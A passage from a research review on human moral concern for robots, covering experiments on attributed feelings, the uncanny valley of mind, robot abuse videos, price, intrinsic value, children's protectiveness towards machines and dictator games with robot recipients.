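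All of these choices were imaginary, and readers of a sad story often sympathize with characters they know are invented. Another online experiment, *Sacrificing the One for the Many*, asked whether people would sacrifice a human, a dog or a human-looking robot to save other people. Participants who read a humanizing description did not answer significantly differently from those who read a neutral one. The description may have to mention feelings to have an effect, which would make the two results compatible, or humanizing a robot may be an unreliable way to raise concern for it.

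Technically simple signs of feeling can raise concern. In doctoral research by Marieke Wieringa, people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot if it simulated distress. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes a pitiful sound from "tinny speakers", sad virtual eyes and trembling arms as enough to make people feel sorry for a machine. A toy manufacturer could add a sad noise cheaply, while a much more expensive industrial robot might show no sign of feeling.

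### Machines with minds can be unnerving

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until they look almost human and people suddenly like them much less. This drop is known as the uncanny valley. In 2017 the psychologists Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler gave the name "uncanny valley of mind" to a related idea, that machines can unnerve people by seeming to think or feel too much like a human. If so, making a machine seem more capable of feeling might turn people against it.

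The Delta-Cray experiment supports this idea. Gray and Wegner also asked people how uneasy the computer made them feel, again from 1 to 5. The computer with emotions scored 3.27, the one that could plan scored 1.36, and the one that was merely powerful scored 1.22. They found a smaller effect with a real robot, Kaspar, which they filmed either from the front, showing its childlike face, or from behind, showing only its wiring. People who saw the face attributed more experience to the robot (1.71 against 1.30) but no more agency, and they felt more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32). Since both groups saw the same machine, its real price and engineering could not explain the difference. Gray and Wegner think that people expect machines to lack feelings and find it disturbing when one seems to have them.

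Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, reached a similar conclusion in four online experiments with written descriptions of robots. Robots with feelings seemed eerier to people than robots that could plan and control themselves, and those seemed eerier than simple tools. The differences were smaller for robots meant to work in nursing, perhaps because people see a use for feelings there.

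Attempts to reproduce the effect with videos have failed. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022), in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, expected people to like a robot with a mind less than one without, and tested whether sympathy would reduce the aversion. In their first experiment, 559 people read that a robot was either a simple tool or able to think and feel. They then watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. In one version, Atlas put boxes on a shelf and walked around. In the other, a man with a hockey stick kept pushing its box away and finally knocked the robot over. Among those who saw the peaceful video, people who had read that the robot could think and feel liked it no less than those who had read that it was a tool (3.71 against 3.69 out of 5).

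The researchers suspected that the video had distracted people from the text, so they ran a second experiment in which a narrator described the robot during the video. This time the 396 participants liked the robot slightly better when it was described as having a mind than when it was described as a tool (3.61 against 3.38). Grundke and colleagues point out that Atlas has no face, looks very mechanical and did nothing in the videos that required feelings. They note that readers of a written description can picture a much more disturbing machine.

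They also asked how empathic, softhearted and compassionate participants felt towards the robot. The averages, out of 5, were:

| | Robot with a mind | Tool robot |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, robot harmed | 3.54 | 3.34 |
| First experiment, robot unharmed | 2.31 | 2.39 |
| Second experiment, robot harmed | 2.83 | 2.25 |
| Second experiment, robot unharmed | 2.57 | 1.91 |

In the first experiment, reading that the robot could feel made no significant difference to empathy, even among people who saw a man knock it over. In the second, it increased empathy, but by about as much when nobody harmed the robot as when the man attacked it. If people sympathized because they thought the attack hurt, we would expect a larger increase when the man attacked. They may instead have felt warmer towards a robot that sounded more like a person.

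Differences between people may explain some of the disagreement. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) reports two experiments, with 391 and 617 participants, that again used written descriptions. People who already had negative attitudes towards robots showed more aversion to the robot with a mind, relative to the tool, while an interest in complex technology reduced the difference. The average result can therefore depend heavily on who takes part.

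### Disliking a machine and still objecting to its mistreatment

People may think it wrong to hurt a feeling machine even if it unnerves them. Liking a thing mostly means wanting it around, while moral concern is about how others may treat it. A person who can't stand rats may still report a neighbour for torturing one. Similarly, believing that a computer feels fear could make it seem creepy and also make it seem cruel to frighten it. Gray and Wegner measured only the unease, so their findings don't count against the view that attributing feelings to a machine raises moral concern for it.

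In the hockey stick experiments, people who felt more empathy for Atlas also tended to like it more, with correlations of .59 and .57. But when Grundke and colleagues compared people with the same level of empathy, those who had seen the man knock the robot over liked it less than those who had seen it work undisturbed. The researchers suggest that a robot that is so easy to interrupt seems incompetent.

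*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* provides more direct evidence that people can object to the mistreatment of a machine they find creepy. Viewers of its robot abuse videos found the two-legged robot the eeriest of the three, although the difference from the humanoid was not significant on every measure. Those who watched the two-legged robot reported as much anger as those who watched the humanoid (4.19 against 4.12), whereas they should have reported less if eeriness suppressed moral concern. Software that analysed viewers' faces through webcams also detected the most anger among those who watched the two-legged robot.

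However, participants rated how eerie the robots were only after watching the abuse. A video of someone repeatedly kicking a machine that gets up again could unsettle viewers whatever the machine looks like, so the eeriness and the anger may both have been reactions to the kicking.

The conjoint experiment suggests that some kinds of dislike reduce moral concern, since people cared less about AIs that did not cooperate with humans. An uncooperative AI might be dangerous, but a robot being kicked to the ground is no threat. This difference could explain why viewers were angry on behalf of a robot they found eerie.

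## Whether monetary value counts when nothing else changes

None of the experiments described so far varied a machine's price while keeping everything else the same. Participants may have guessed at a price, but these experiments can't show whether their guesses explain the results. A strict test would show all participants the same robot doing the same things. It would tell a random half that the robot cost $500 and the other half that it cost $50,000, then ask everyone how wrong it would be to kick it down the stairs.

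No published experiment appears to have tested whether price alone changes an artifact's perceived moral status. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* compares 11 features, but price is not among them. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* varied the robot's form but not its price, although one viewer objected that it was "wasteful and disrespectful to destroy property". The available evidence comes from experiments on mugs, antiques and buildings, and from a series of robot experiments that varied how much money the robots were expected to earn.

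### What a strict test needs

Participants may take a high price as a sign of a cleverer machine, so researchers would need to give a reason for the price that is unrelated to the robot's abilities. For example, all participants could read that the robot's casing contains a certain metal, and half could also read that the metal has become a hundred times more expensive. A story about a bargain would work less well, because a robot bought cheaply could still cost $50,000 to replace.

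Researchers would also need to check that both groups thought the robot equally intelligent, lifelike and capable of feeling. If the groups still judged the kicking differently, the price itself would have caused the difference.

Even if price alone changed people's judgments, this could reflect concern for the owner, who loses more when a $50,000 robot breaks. It would help to ask about yelling, which does no damage, as well as kicking, and to repeat the experiment with a coffee machine at the same two prices. If a higher price made smashing the coffee machine seem worse by the same amount, there would be no reason to think that price had raised the robot's perceived moral status.

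None of this is expensive to run online. About 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

### Breaking one mug to save five

The closest thing to a strict test is *It's personal* (Millar, Starmans and colleagues, 2016), which used mugs in an adaptation of the trolley problem. In the original problem, people usually accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not pushing someone into its path to stop it. The researchers tested whether people also object to using property in this way, and whether it matters how much the owner values it personally. The legal theorist Margaret Radin had argued in 1982 that some possessions are so bound up with their owner's identity that nothing can make up for losing them.

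The first experiment had 391 participants in the United States. In one story, spilled paint was running towards five posters. Some participants read that a person could stop the paint by putting a sixth poster in its way. Others read that the person could block the paint with something else, which would divert it towards the sixth poster. A second story used clocks and a runaway dolly. Each object had a different owner, and in each story either all the objects were personally important to their owners or none were. Every object was inexpensive, because participants might otherwise have assumed that a treasured poster was also expensive.

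Participants rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable it would be to destroy the sixth object. When the objects were unimportant to their owners, the ratings did not depend on whether the person used the sixth object as a shield or ruined it as a side effect. When the objects were important, participants were less willing to accept using one as a shield.

The second experiment added price. Its 788 participants read about someone who could save five mugs by sacrificing a sixth. The mugs were either expensive or inexpensive and, independently, either important to their owners or not. As before, participants were less accepting of the sacrifice when the mugs were personally important (p = .002), but only if the person destroyed the sixth mug directly. Price had no significant effect, alone or in combination with other factors (all p ≥ .190).

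About 390 people read about expensive mugs and about as many read about inexpensive ones, so the study would probably have detected an effect larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. But a mug can only sound so expensive, and Millar and colleagues note that they did not specify very high sums. They contrast their result with an earlier study by Gold and colleagues, in which a person could save five people's £10,000 contracts by making a sixth person lose one. In that study, people did object more to causing the loss directly than to causing it as a side effect. Millar and colleagues suggest that large sums may matter where small ones don't, or that participants assumed a £10,000 contract would be personally important to its holder. If large sums do matter, the mug result may not extend to humanoid robots, which are closer in price to the contracts than to the mugs.

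The design also makes price cancel out. Suppose an expensive mug costs $100 and a cheap one $5. Breaking one mug to save five loses $100 and saves $500 if the mugs are expensive, and loses $5 and saves $25 if they are cheap. Someone who thought only about money would approve both times. We would therefore expect the null result both from people who ignore price and from people who care only about money. We can't infer from it whether people would think it worse to smash a $100 mug than a $5 mug for no reason, which is much closer to the question about robots.

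The experiment does count against the idea that a high price makes people reluctant to destroy an object even to save more like it. Personal importance seems to have this effect to some extent. Participants were reluctant to smash one treasured mug even to save five others, which Millar and colleagues note is odd if all that matters is how many treasures survive. Participants treated the cherished mugs, but not the expensive ones, a little like the people in the trolley problem.

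Participants may not have attributed moral status even to the cherished mugs. Millar and colleagues think people saw direct destruction of a treasured possession as a way of harming its owner. They cite their earlier study of tapestries (2014), in which participants found it perfectly acceptable for the owner of a unique tapestry to sacrifice it to save others. If participants had thought the tapestry mattered for its own sake, ownership should have made less difference.

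Participants were also asked what is "acceptable", which could mean socially or legally acceptable. An experiment on mugs, which people don't think have feelings, also can't test whether price matters only for things that people already half believe have a mind. A high price might, for example, make it harder to dismiss an android as a toy.

### Objects that matter without life or mind

In 2001 the Taliban blew up the Buddhas of Bamiyan, two enormous statues about 1,500 years old, and people around the world were outraged, even though the statues could not feel anything. Bastian, Crimston and colleagues argue in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* (2023) that people think some objects matter for their own sake because they are beautiful, sacred, rare or old. If the paper is right, a robot could matter to people without seeming to be alive or to have a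 mind.

The researchers distinguish intrinsic value, which a thing has in its own right, from extrinsic value, which it has as a means to something else. After asking people for examples of each, they drew up 11 pairs. An antique table was paired with a new one, an original Picasso with a print, a collection of rare eighteenth-century coins with a roll of new bank notes, and a sea turtle with turtle meat. In the first three studies, participants rated how wrong it would be to destroy each of the 22 things. In the fifth, they judged a single object that the researchers had described in one of two ways. The average ratings, on seven-point scales, were:

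| Study | Participants | Intrinsic value | Extrinsic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary circumstances | 98 | 5.79 | 3.64 |
| 2. Last person on Earth | 102 | 4.64 | 3.06 |
| 3. Economic value also rated | 109 | 5.90 | 4.26 |
| 5. Same object, two descriptions | 412 | 5.69 | 4.61 |

In Study 1, the researchers also looked at which people most strongly condemned the destruction of the 11 intrinsically valuable things. The best predictor was a belief that the loss would matter to other people, followed by a belief that the things had intrinsic value. Much of the perceived wrongness may therefore have come from concern for people who love old tables and Picassos, rather than for the objects themselves.

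Study 2 was meant to remove those people. Participants imagined that the world had collapsed and that the last man, before leaving for another planet, decided to destroy many of the things that remained. On an empty planet nothing has a price, and bank notes are only paper. Participants still thought it clearly worse to destroy the intrinsically valuable item in every pair. But they gave the other items an average rating of 3.06, well above the bottom of the scale, even though it is hard to say whom the loss of a coal mine could hurt. Some participants may have disliked the man's character or not fully imagined that everyone else was gone.

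Study 3 addressed money directly by also asking participants to rate how "economically valuable" and how useful each thing was. Each was a single rating from 1 to 7, with no mention of a sum. Bastian and colleagues report the ends of both scales as "not at all wrong" and "very wrong", which doesn't fit the questions and is presumably a slip in the write-up. If participants saw those labels, their ratings would be hard to interpret.

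The two sets of things were almost equal in economic value (4.52 for the intrinsically valuable set and 4.43 for the other), yet their wrongness ratings differed by more than a point and a half. This shows that something other than economic value matters a good deal. It doesn't show that economic value is irrelevant, because economic value barely varied between the sets.

People who saw more economic value in the 11 intrinsically valuable things also thought it slightly more wrong to destroy them, but the relationship could easily be due to chance (a standardized coefficient of .11, p = .269). The coefficient for intrinsic value was .41. The study had 109 participants, so a modest effect of economic value remains possible.

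### Sixty things from rubbish to rainforests

Study 4 is the most informative about price because it covered the widest range of things. The researchers had 108 people rate 60 items, including a rainforest, a wedding ring, a highway, a new car and a pig. The list included "robot" as one of five examples of things without a mind, along with a digital clock, a table, a vegetable and a computer. They averaged the ratings for each item and calculated how closely the different qualities correlated across the 60 items. A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

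| Quality | Correlation with wrongness of destroying | Correlation with economic value |
|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | .69 | −.02 |
| Sacred | .65 | −.18 |
| Old | .49 | .04 |
| Has a mind | .46 | −.12 |
| Rare | .42 | .32 |
| Personal or sentimental | .17 | −.03 |
| Useful | −.03 | .46 |
| Economically valuable | .05 | – |

An item's economic value was practically unrelated to how wrong people thought it was to destroy it. Economic value was also nearly unrelated (.14) to the smallest payment participants would accept to destroy the item themselves, on a scale from $100 to a refusal at any price. This is surprising, because anyone who expected to compensate the owner should have asked for more to destroy a car than a rose.

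With only 60 items, the true correlation between economic value and wrongness could be as high as about .3. The items also differ in so many other ways that an effect of price might not show up. People, dogs and cemeteries matter a great deal to most of us, but few people would call them economically valuable. A new car is valuable but easy to replace. People may still think it worse to smash a $50,000 car than a $500 one, but comparing such different kinds of items is a poor way to test that.

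Study 5 avoids that problem by keeping the object constant. Each participant saw a picture of an old-growth forest, a cricket, a gemstone or a table. A short text emphasized either the object's economic value and usefulness or qualities such as its beauty, rarity, age or mental capacity. Participants who read about qualities such as beauty rated destroying the object about one point more wrong. They also thought that someone who destroyed it for no reason deserved more punishment (4.44 against 3.90), but they would not give significantly more time to a campaign to shame the person. The difference in wrongness remained when the researchers adjusted for participants' views of the object's economic value, usefulness and capacity to feel, and for how much its loss would matter to others.

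This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price. One description praised the object's beauty or rarity, the other praised its economic value and usefulness, and there was no plain description to compare them with. Calling a table economically valuable might have made destroying it seem more wrong, though by less than calling it old and beautiful, or it might have made destroying it seem less wrong by encouraging participants to think of the table as merchandise. The effects of economic value and usefulness also can't be separated, because the same description mentioned both. A rare and beautiful gemstone sounds expensive too, so some participants who read nothing about money may have pictured the more expensive stone.

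### Beautiful buildings

If beauty alone can raise an object's moral status, a well-made machine might gain moral status from its beauty. In *Beyond aesthetic judgment*, Klebl, Luo and Bastian (2020) tested whether people attribute more moral standing to beautiful things than to ugly ones. Their six studies, with 1,662 participants in total, covered animals, human faces, landscapes and buildings.

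Participants felt a stronger desire to protect the beautiful buildings than the ugly ones. People can want to protect a building for reasons unrelated to its moral standing, such as wanting to live in it. The researchers therefore ran follow-up studies with a scale that measured moral standing more explicitly, including by asking how morally wrong it would be to harm the building (Young, 2021, *We believe that beautiful animals are more deserving of our protection*). The beautiful buildings again scored higher.

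Klebl and colleagues think this happens because people see beautiful things as pure and ugly things as impure, and are reluctant to harm what is pure. But according to Ellwood (2021), in *People perceive humans, animals, and landscapes that are beautiful…*, participants also found the beautiful buildings more inspiring, more useful and older, and in the statistical analysis each of these helped to account for the desire to protect them. The beautiful and ugly buildings were also not the same buildings, and a cathedral costs more than a concrete garage. Ratings of usefulness would capture only part of that difference in cost.

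### Whether a costly robot could benefit

Bastian and colleagues accept that people may see expensive things as more beautiful or sentimental, and so as having more intrinsic value, just as an original painting fetches a high price because people admire it. If this happens with robots, then in a test where only the stated price differs, the group that reads "$50,000" might find the same machine more handsome and think it worse to smash.

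The 60 items offer little support for this. Economic value correlated with rarity but hardly at all with beauty, and its correlation with intrinsic value was only .04. These figures make rarity the most plausible link between price and moral status. An android of which only one exists is both rare and expensive, and people might regret its destruction as they would regret losing the last copy of a book. But their regret would then come from its rarity rather than its price. Building 10,000 more would make the android both cheaper and less rare, so to separate the two effects, researchers would have to tell some participants that the robot is unique and others that it is one of many, while keeping the price the same.

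Advanced machines are usually new, and that counts against them. The researchers chose newness as one of the qualities to represent low intrinsic value, and when they asked people for examples of new things, the resulting list included an iPhone, an Apple Watch and a 3D printer. An eighteenth-century automaton that can only write a few words with a quill is far simpler than a modern warehouse robot, but most people would probably think it worse to smash the automaton.

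Across the 60 items, the more useful a thing seemed, the less intrinsic value people thought it had, with a correlation of −.36. A robot that is sophisticated because it does many jobs well may therefore be seen as having less intrinsic value. Workmanship seems more likely to raise perceived moral status, at least where it produces beauty, though neither group of researchers tested this. An android with an attractive face might benefit in particular, because Klebl and colleagues found that people felt more protective of attractive human faces than of unattractive ones. That benefit would come from the android's appearance rather than its price, since an ugly industrial arm can be expensive too.

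Much of this may also not be perceived moral status, if that means a belief that harm would wrong the thing itself. In Study 1, Bastian and colleagues asked whether the destruction of each thing would matter to the thing. The intrinsically valuable set averaged only 2.74 out of 7, even though it included a sea turtle and an ecosystem. Most participants evidently thought it very wrong to destroy a Picasso without thinking that its destruction would matter to the painting. They may have believed that the world would be worse without it, whereas people object to kicking a dog because it harms the dog.

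Bastian and colleagues discuss a related objection, that beauty and sentimental value exist only for the people who perceive them, so concern for beautiful things is really concern for the people who enjoy them. They reply that the perception of minds also depends on the perceiver, since people's own needs affect how much feeling they see in others. This is a fair point about psychology, but believing that a robot would suffer is still different from believing that it is well made.

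### Robots that make money and robots that keep people company

Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, come closest to varying a robot's monetary value. They described robots as having either economic value, defined as the profits the robots would bring to companies, or social value, defined as support and companionship for people.

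In their Study 1a, 151 people in public libraries and cafés in London read short descriptions of four robots. All participants read about the same basic abilities, but one group also read that the robots could do economic jobs, such as selling things in shops, and another that they could do social jobs, such as caring for lonely people. A third group read nothing about jobs. Participants then rated the robots' capacity for emotion and for thinking from 0 to 100. The social robots scored 25.9 for emotion, the economic robots 13.5, and the robots without a stated job 11.6. All three kinds scored between 64 and 69 for thinking.

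Study 1b repeated the comparison with 50 people who each judged all three kinds of robot. The text now stated outright that analysts expected the robot to have great economic or social value. Emotion ratings were again higher for the social robot (27.3) than for the economic one (17.1) or the one with no stated value (18.8), and thinking ratings again hardly differed.

In Study 2, the researchers showed 172 people photographs of the heads and shoulders of three robots. They described one robot as having high value and another as having low value, and said nothing about the third. For half the participants this meant economic value, and for the other half social value. Each robot appeared equally often with each description, so its looks could not explain the results.

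People rated a robot of low economic value at 51.3 for thinking, compared with 59.1 for one of high economic value and 60.1 for one without a description. Low economic value therefore reduced how much thinking people attributed to a robot, but high economic value did not increase it. Wang and Krumhuber expected this, since people think of robots as profitable machines by default. Neither level of economic value changed how much emotion people attributed to the robot, but high social value raised it to 36.9, compared with 24.7 with no description and 26.9 with low social value.

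The 110 participants in Study 3 imagined that an electromagnetic wave was about to hit a laboratory with four robots in it, and that they could put only three of the robots in a shielded room. They rated on seven-point scales how willing they would be to sacrifice each robot, and how much pain and sadness it would feel from the shock.

| Robot | Willingness to sacrifice | Pain and sadness |
|---|---|---|
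| High social value | 2.95 | 3.62 |
| High economic value | 3.60 | 2.29 |
| Low economic value | 5.45 | 2.35 |
| Low social value | 5.56 | 2.43 |

Wang and Krumhuber emphasize that people were most protective of the robot with high social value, and they link this to the feelings people attributed to it. Across all ratings, people were less willing to sacrifice robots that seemed to feel more, although the correlation was moderate (−.33). People's protectiveness toward the social robot is consistent with a later conjoint experiment by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in which companion AIs scored higher.

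High economic value made people much less willing to sacrifice a robot, by 1.85 points, which is about 70% of the effect of high social value. But it did not make the robot seem any more able to feel. Something other than attributed experience must have protected the profitable robot, most likely that people did not want to waste it. They had to give up one of four robots, so it made sense to choose the least valuable, as they presumably would have done with four coffee machines.

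The results for the mugs also fit this. All six mugs were worth the same, so price gave participants no reason to prefer one outcome to another, and it had no effect. The four robots were worth different amounts, and participants kept the valuable ones. In both cases, people could have been trying to save as much monetary value as possible, without thinking that this value gave an object any moral claim on them.

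A robot's expected profits differ from its price, however. A cheap warehouse robot may earn more than an expensive android in a university laboratory. Profits and price often rise together, because companies will pay more for a machine that earns more, but they can suggest different things about the robot. A prediction of low profits suggests that the robot doesn't work very well, which could be why people thought it less able to think. A low price could just as easily mean that the manufacturer has become good at making it.

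The social and economic categories also overlap. In a pilot study with 56 people, Wang and Krumhuber found that robots with social jobs scored 67.3 out of 100 for economic value, not far below the 78.9 for robots with economic jobs. The descriptions gave no prices, and people may well have assumed that a robot that can talk with a lonely person is expensive. The extra protection for social robots could therefore include some reluctance to lose a costly machine.

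## Whether sophisticated robots receive more concern than simple ones

Adults' concern for a robot seems to rise with how humanlike or likeable it is, and less clearly with how advanced it is. In one study, children were as protective of a vacuum cleaner as of a humanoid. Studies that compare simple machines with advanced ones mostly use real products, which differ in more than sophistication, so each comparison has confounds. Several comparisons with different weaknesses can still narrow down which difference matters.

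### A vacuum cleaner, a speaker and a humanoid

Flanagan and colleagues asked 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about three machines: a Roomba vacuum cleaner, an Amazon Alexa speaker, and Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot that researchers often use. The children first watched short videos in which the Roomba cleaned a bedroom carpet and turned when it met furniture, Alexa answered a man's questions, and Nao recited lines from a film and gestured.

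The children then answered questions about what the machine could feel and think. They also said whether it was okay to hit it and to yell at it. The researchers scored "okay" as 0 and "not okay" from 1 (a little bit) to 3 (a lot).

| Average rating | Roomba | Alexa | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, such as pain and fear (0 to 3) | 0.35 | – | 0.83 |
| Mind, such as thinking (0 to 3) | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
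| Moral treatment (0 to 3) | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| More like a computer (0) or a person (5) | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.08 |

The paper also gives 0.83 for Alexa's experience, presumably by mistake, because its statistical tests show Alexa well below Nao and about the same as the Roomba.

Children rated Nao's capacity for experience more than twice as high as the Roomba's and thought it was more like a person. But they were about equally protective of all three machines, and the small differences in moral treatment could easily be due to chance (p = .237).

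A result like this shows only that the researchers failed to find a difference. An equivalence test can show that two ratings are nearly the same, by checking whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin the researchers are willing to ignore. Flanagan and colleagues chose a margin of 0.5 points, and the ratings for both Alexa and the Roomba were equivalent to Nao's within it. The researchers had not registered this test in advance.

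Half a point is a wide margin, about half a standard deviation. Nao and the Roomba differed by slightly less than that for experience, 0.48 points, and the researchers treat that as a real difference. A gap in moral treatment almost as large could have counted as no gap. The observed gap in moral treatment was much smaller, however, at 0.08 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.21. If children did favour Nao, they probably did so by no more than about a fifth of a point.

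The finding fits poorly with the view that concern increases with attributed experience. But even Nao's average score for experience was below 1 ("a little bit"), so the difference between the machines may have been too small to affect how protective children were. Children who attributed more experience to the machines did tend to be more protective of them.

The children also knew the household machines better. About 82% were familiar with Alexa and 69% with the Roomba, but only 11% with Nao. A child may object to hitting a Roomba because the family owns one, or because hitting it would get the child into trouble. Either reason could raise concern for the household machines and hide an advantage for Nao over an equally unfamiliar vacuum cleaner. Familiarity could also lower concern, since a child who has seen a Roomba get stuck under a sofa knows its limits.

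The researchers asked parents which kinds of technology their children had used and scored each child by the number of kinds, from zero to four. This score made no significant difference to the answers. But it did not measure how much a child had used each kind, so a child who had once visited a house with a Roomba could get the same score as a child who had one at home.

Some children objected at least a little to hitting or yelling at machines that they didn't think could feel. Even an objection to yelling can reflect concern for property, as when one 10-year-old explained that "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly". Another objected "because the robot will actually feel really sad". The study had no ordinary object for comparison, and children who have learned not to hit things might have been just as protective of a lamp.

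Nao's price doesn't seem to have raised its perceived moral status either. Flanagan and colleagues describe the robots in most research as expensive and specialized, unlike household technology. But few children can know what a Nao costs, so this is weak evidence about whether price matters.

### Human shape and animal shape

*Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents* (Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) included living things, humanoid and animal-like robots, and ordinary objects. According to *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, a later paper on children's ideas of fairness, the researchers "harmed" each thing by placing a box over it and recorded how children aged 4 to 10 reacted. Children thought that robots deserved better treatment than objects but worse treatment than living things. The box did no damage, so concern for property is unlikely to explain why robots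 ranked above objects.

The robots' shape mattered too. Older children were more accepting than younger ones of harm to objects and animal-like robots, but not of harm to humanoid robots or living things. As children grow older, they may treat a robot dog more like an object while remaining protective of a humanoid robot. The children thought it equally wrong to physically harm a dog and a child, so this was not a general preference for the human form.

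The results for Nao do not fit this pattern. Flanagan and colleagues found that concern fell with age for all three of their machines, at rates that did not differ significantly. The two studies used different machines and different kinds of harm, so the humanoids in the other study may have had some appeal, apart from their shape, that Nao lacked.

Among studies of adults, *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) has the best comparison of robot shapes because it used two Boston Dynamics robots, the humanoid Atlas and the doglike Spot. Both are highly advanced and look clearly mechanical, so they differ in shape but are roughly equal in engineering.

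Each of the 160 participants watched one video. Some saw Atlas or Spot demonstrate its abilities. Others saw a person mistreat one of these robots during a task, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. A fifth group saw a Roomba at work. Nobody mistreated the Roomba, and the researchers left it out of their comparisons of moral concern, so the study can't show whether people care more about Atlas than about a Roomba.

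Participants rated how far the robot they saw deserved compassion, fairness and protection from harm. Those who saw someone mistreat Atlas rated it higher than those who saw someone mistreat Spot rated Spot (p = .006). They also thought the mistreatment more wrong, averaging 3.13 for Atlas and 3.91 for Spot on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). This second difference was barely significant (p = .048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for participants' gender (p = .060).

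By contrast, participants attributed more mental capacities to Spot than to Atlas, and they thought Spot more conscious when nobody interfered with the robots. Opening a door seems to have made Spot appear more conscious, and Küster and colleagues suggest that it impressed people because it was unexpectedly human behaviour for a doglike machine. Yet participants did not think that an undisturbed Spot deserved significantly more protection than an undisturbed Atlas (p = .399).

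Küster and colleagues conclude that moral concern may not depend on attributed consciousness. They connect this with relational ethics, which holds that a thing's moral status depends on how it relates to us rather than on its inner properties. But each video had only about 32 viewers. The researchers also took the videos from YouTube instead of filming matched scenes, so the blows to Atlas may simply have looked harder.

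The two advanced robots also made people more uneasy. On a nine-point scale of discomfort with robots in general, participants averaged 4.64 after watching Spot, 4.22 after Atlas and 3.13 after the Roomba. They knew the Roomba best, so its familiarity may have reassured them more than its simplicity did.

### From simple robots to humanlike ones

Other studies of adults compared a wider range of robots. In *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008) report that people who saw humans mistreat robots felt more empathy for the more human-looking ones. They found the same in a web experiment with 120 people, published in 2009.

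*The effect of conversation on altruism* (Maalouly, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants watched film clips about a human boy or one of four robots, which ranged from something like a Roomba to a humanlike android. Some clips were neutral and others showed cruel treatment. Participants also said which of the robots they would save in an earthquake, and that they would take greater risks to save the humanlike ones.

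This range makes a difference in concern easy to detect but hard to explain, because an android is also more advanced and more expensive than a Roomba. Each robot appeared in a different film, and filmmakers use dialogue, music and plot to win sympathy for a character. The answers to the earthquake question could also reflect the robots' monetary value, as in Wang and Krumhuber's choice between four robots.

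The empathy ratings are less open to that objection, since people can value a machine without feeling sorry for it. In the web experiment, however, participants with a greater general ability to empathize did not report more empathy for the robots, so the ratings may have measured something other than ordinary empathy, such as how humanlike participants found the robots.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* used a narrower range, with no household appliance. The average responses of its 201 participants to the three abuse videos were:

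| | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry facial expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Anger rose from the spider to the two-legged robot and then levelled off, whereas a steady rise with human likeness would have made reactions to the humanoid the strongest. Two legs and an upright posture may be enough to raise concern, with an expressive face adding little. Or the two robots may have been too similar to show a difference, since viewers did not rate the humanoid as significantly more human than the two-legged robot.

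The evidence on guilt is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the detailed comparisons, guilt was clearly higher for the two-legged robot than for the spider, but the difference between the humanoid and the spider fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The summary describes guilt as significantly higher for both of these more humanlike robots.

The facial expression counts are very small. Viewers averaged 0.16 brief angry expressions each, so most showed none, and a few very expressive people could have produced the peak for the two-legged robot.

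The type of robot accounted for about 8% of the variation in anger and 3% of the variation in guilt. Most of the variation must have come from differences between viewers or from chance. Because the three videos also showed different kinds of abuse, the effect of human likeness alone on anger may be smaller than 8%.

### Giving money to robots

In a dictator game, one participant receives money and decides how much of it to give to a recipient, who has no say. Researchers usually treat the gift as a sign of generosity. In *Behavioral-economic Games with Commercially Available Robots*, de Kleijn, Dev and Mukherjee (2024) showed 361 engineering students in India photographs of 18 robots and asked how much of an imaginary 250 rupees, about $3, the students would give to each robot.

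The average offer was half the money. Offers ranged from 31% for Cubelets, a set of small robotic blocks, to 74% for the humanoid Sophia. Three other humanoids, Nao, Asimo and Pepper, also received relatively large shares.

Before each offer, the students answered 12 questions about the robot on sliding scales. For each question, analysed separately, the table shows how much more of the money students offered, in percentage points, if they answered at the top of the scale rather than the bottom.

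| Question about the robot | Difference in offer |
|---|---|
| Would you want to have it? | 42.4 |
| How much do you like it? | 36.9 |
| Would you like to touch it? | 36.5 |
| Would you let it take care of your family? | 31.0 |
| How friendly is it? | 30.2 |
| Would you let it cook for you? | 27.4 |
| Does it think like a human? | 24.9 |
| Would you let it vacuum your house? | 23.1 |
| Can it plan its own actions? | 22.9 |
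| How physically similar is it to a human? | 21.1 |
| Can it feel emotions? | 19.5 |
| How creepy is it? | −18.8 |

Wanting to own the robot was the best predictor of students' offers, and believing that it could feel emotions was among the weakest. This pattern would make more sense if students were estimating what the robot was worth to them than if their offers expressed moral concern. The wording may have encouraged them to do so, since "how much would you give this robot?" is close to "how much would you give for this robot?"

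*Dictator game decisions with robot recipients* (Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee, 2026) reports four further studies with 451 students in India and the Netherlands. In the first two, which used imaginary money, students gave the robots an average of 48% of it. In the third, students made 18 decisions knowing that the researchers would pick one at random and pay them whatever they had kept, and the average fell to 35%.

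In the fourth study, also with real money, students were first asked whether they wanted to give the robot anything. They said yes only 39% of the time, and the average gift fell to 18%. Much of the earlier generosity may therefore have come from students thinking that the researchers expected them to share. For comparison, reviews of many games between humans put the average gift at just under 30%.

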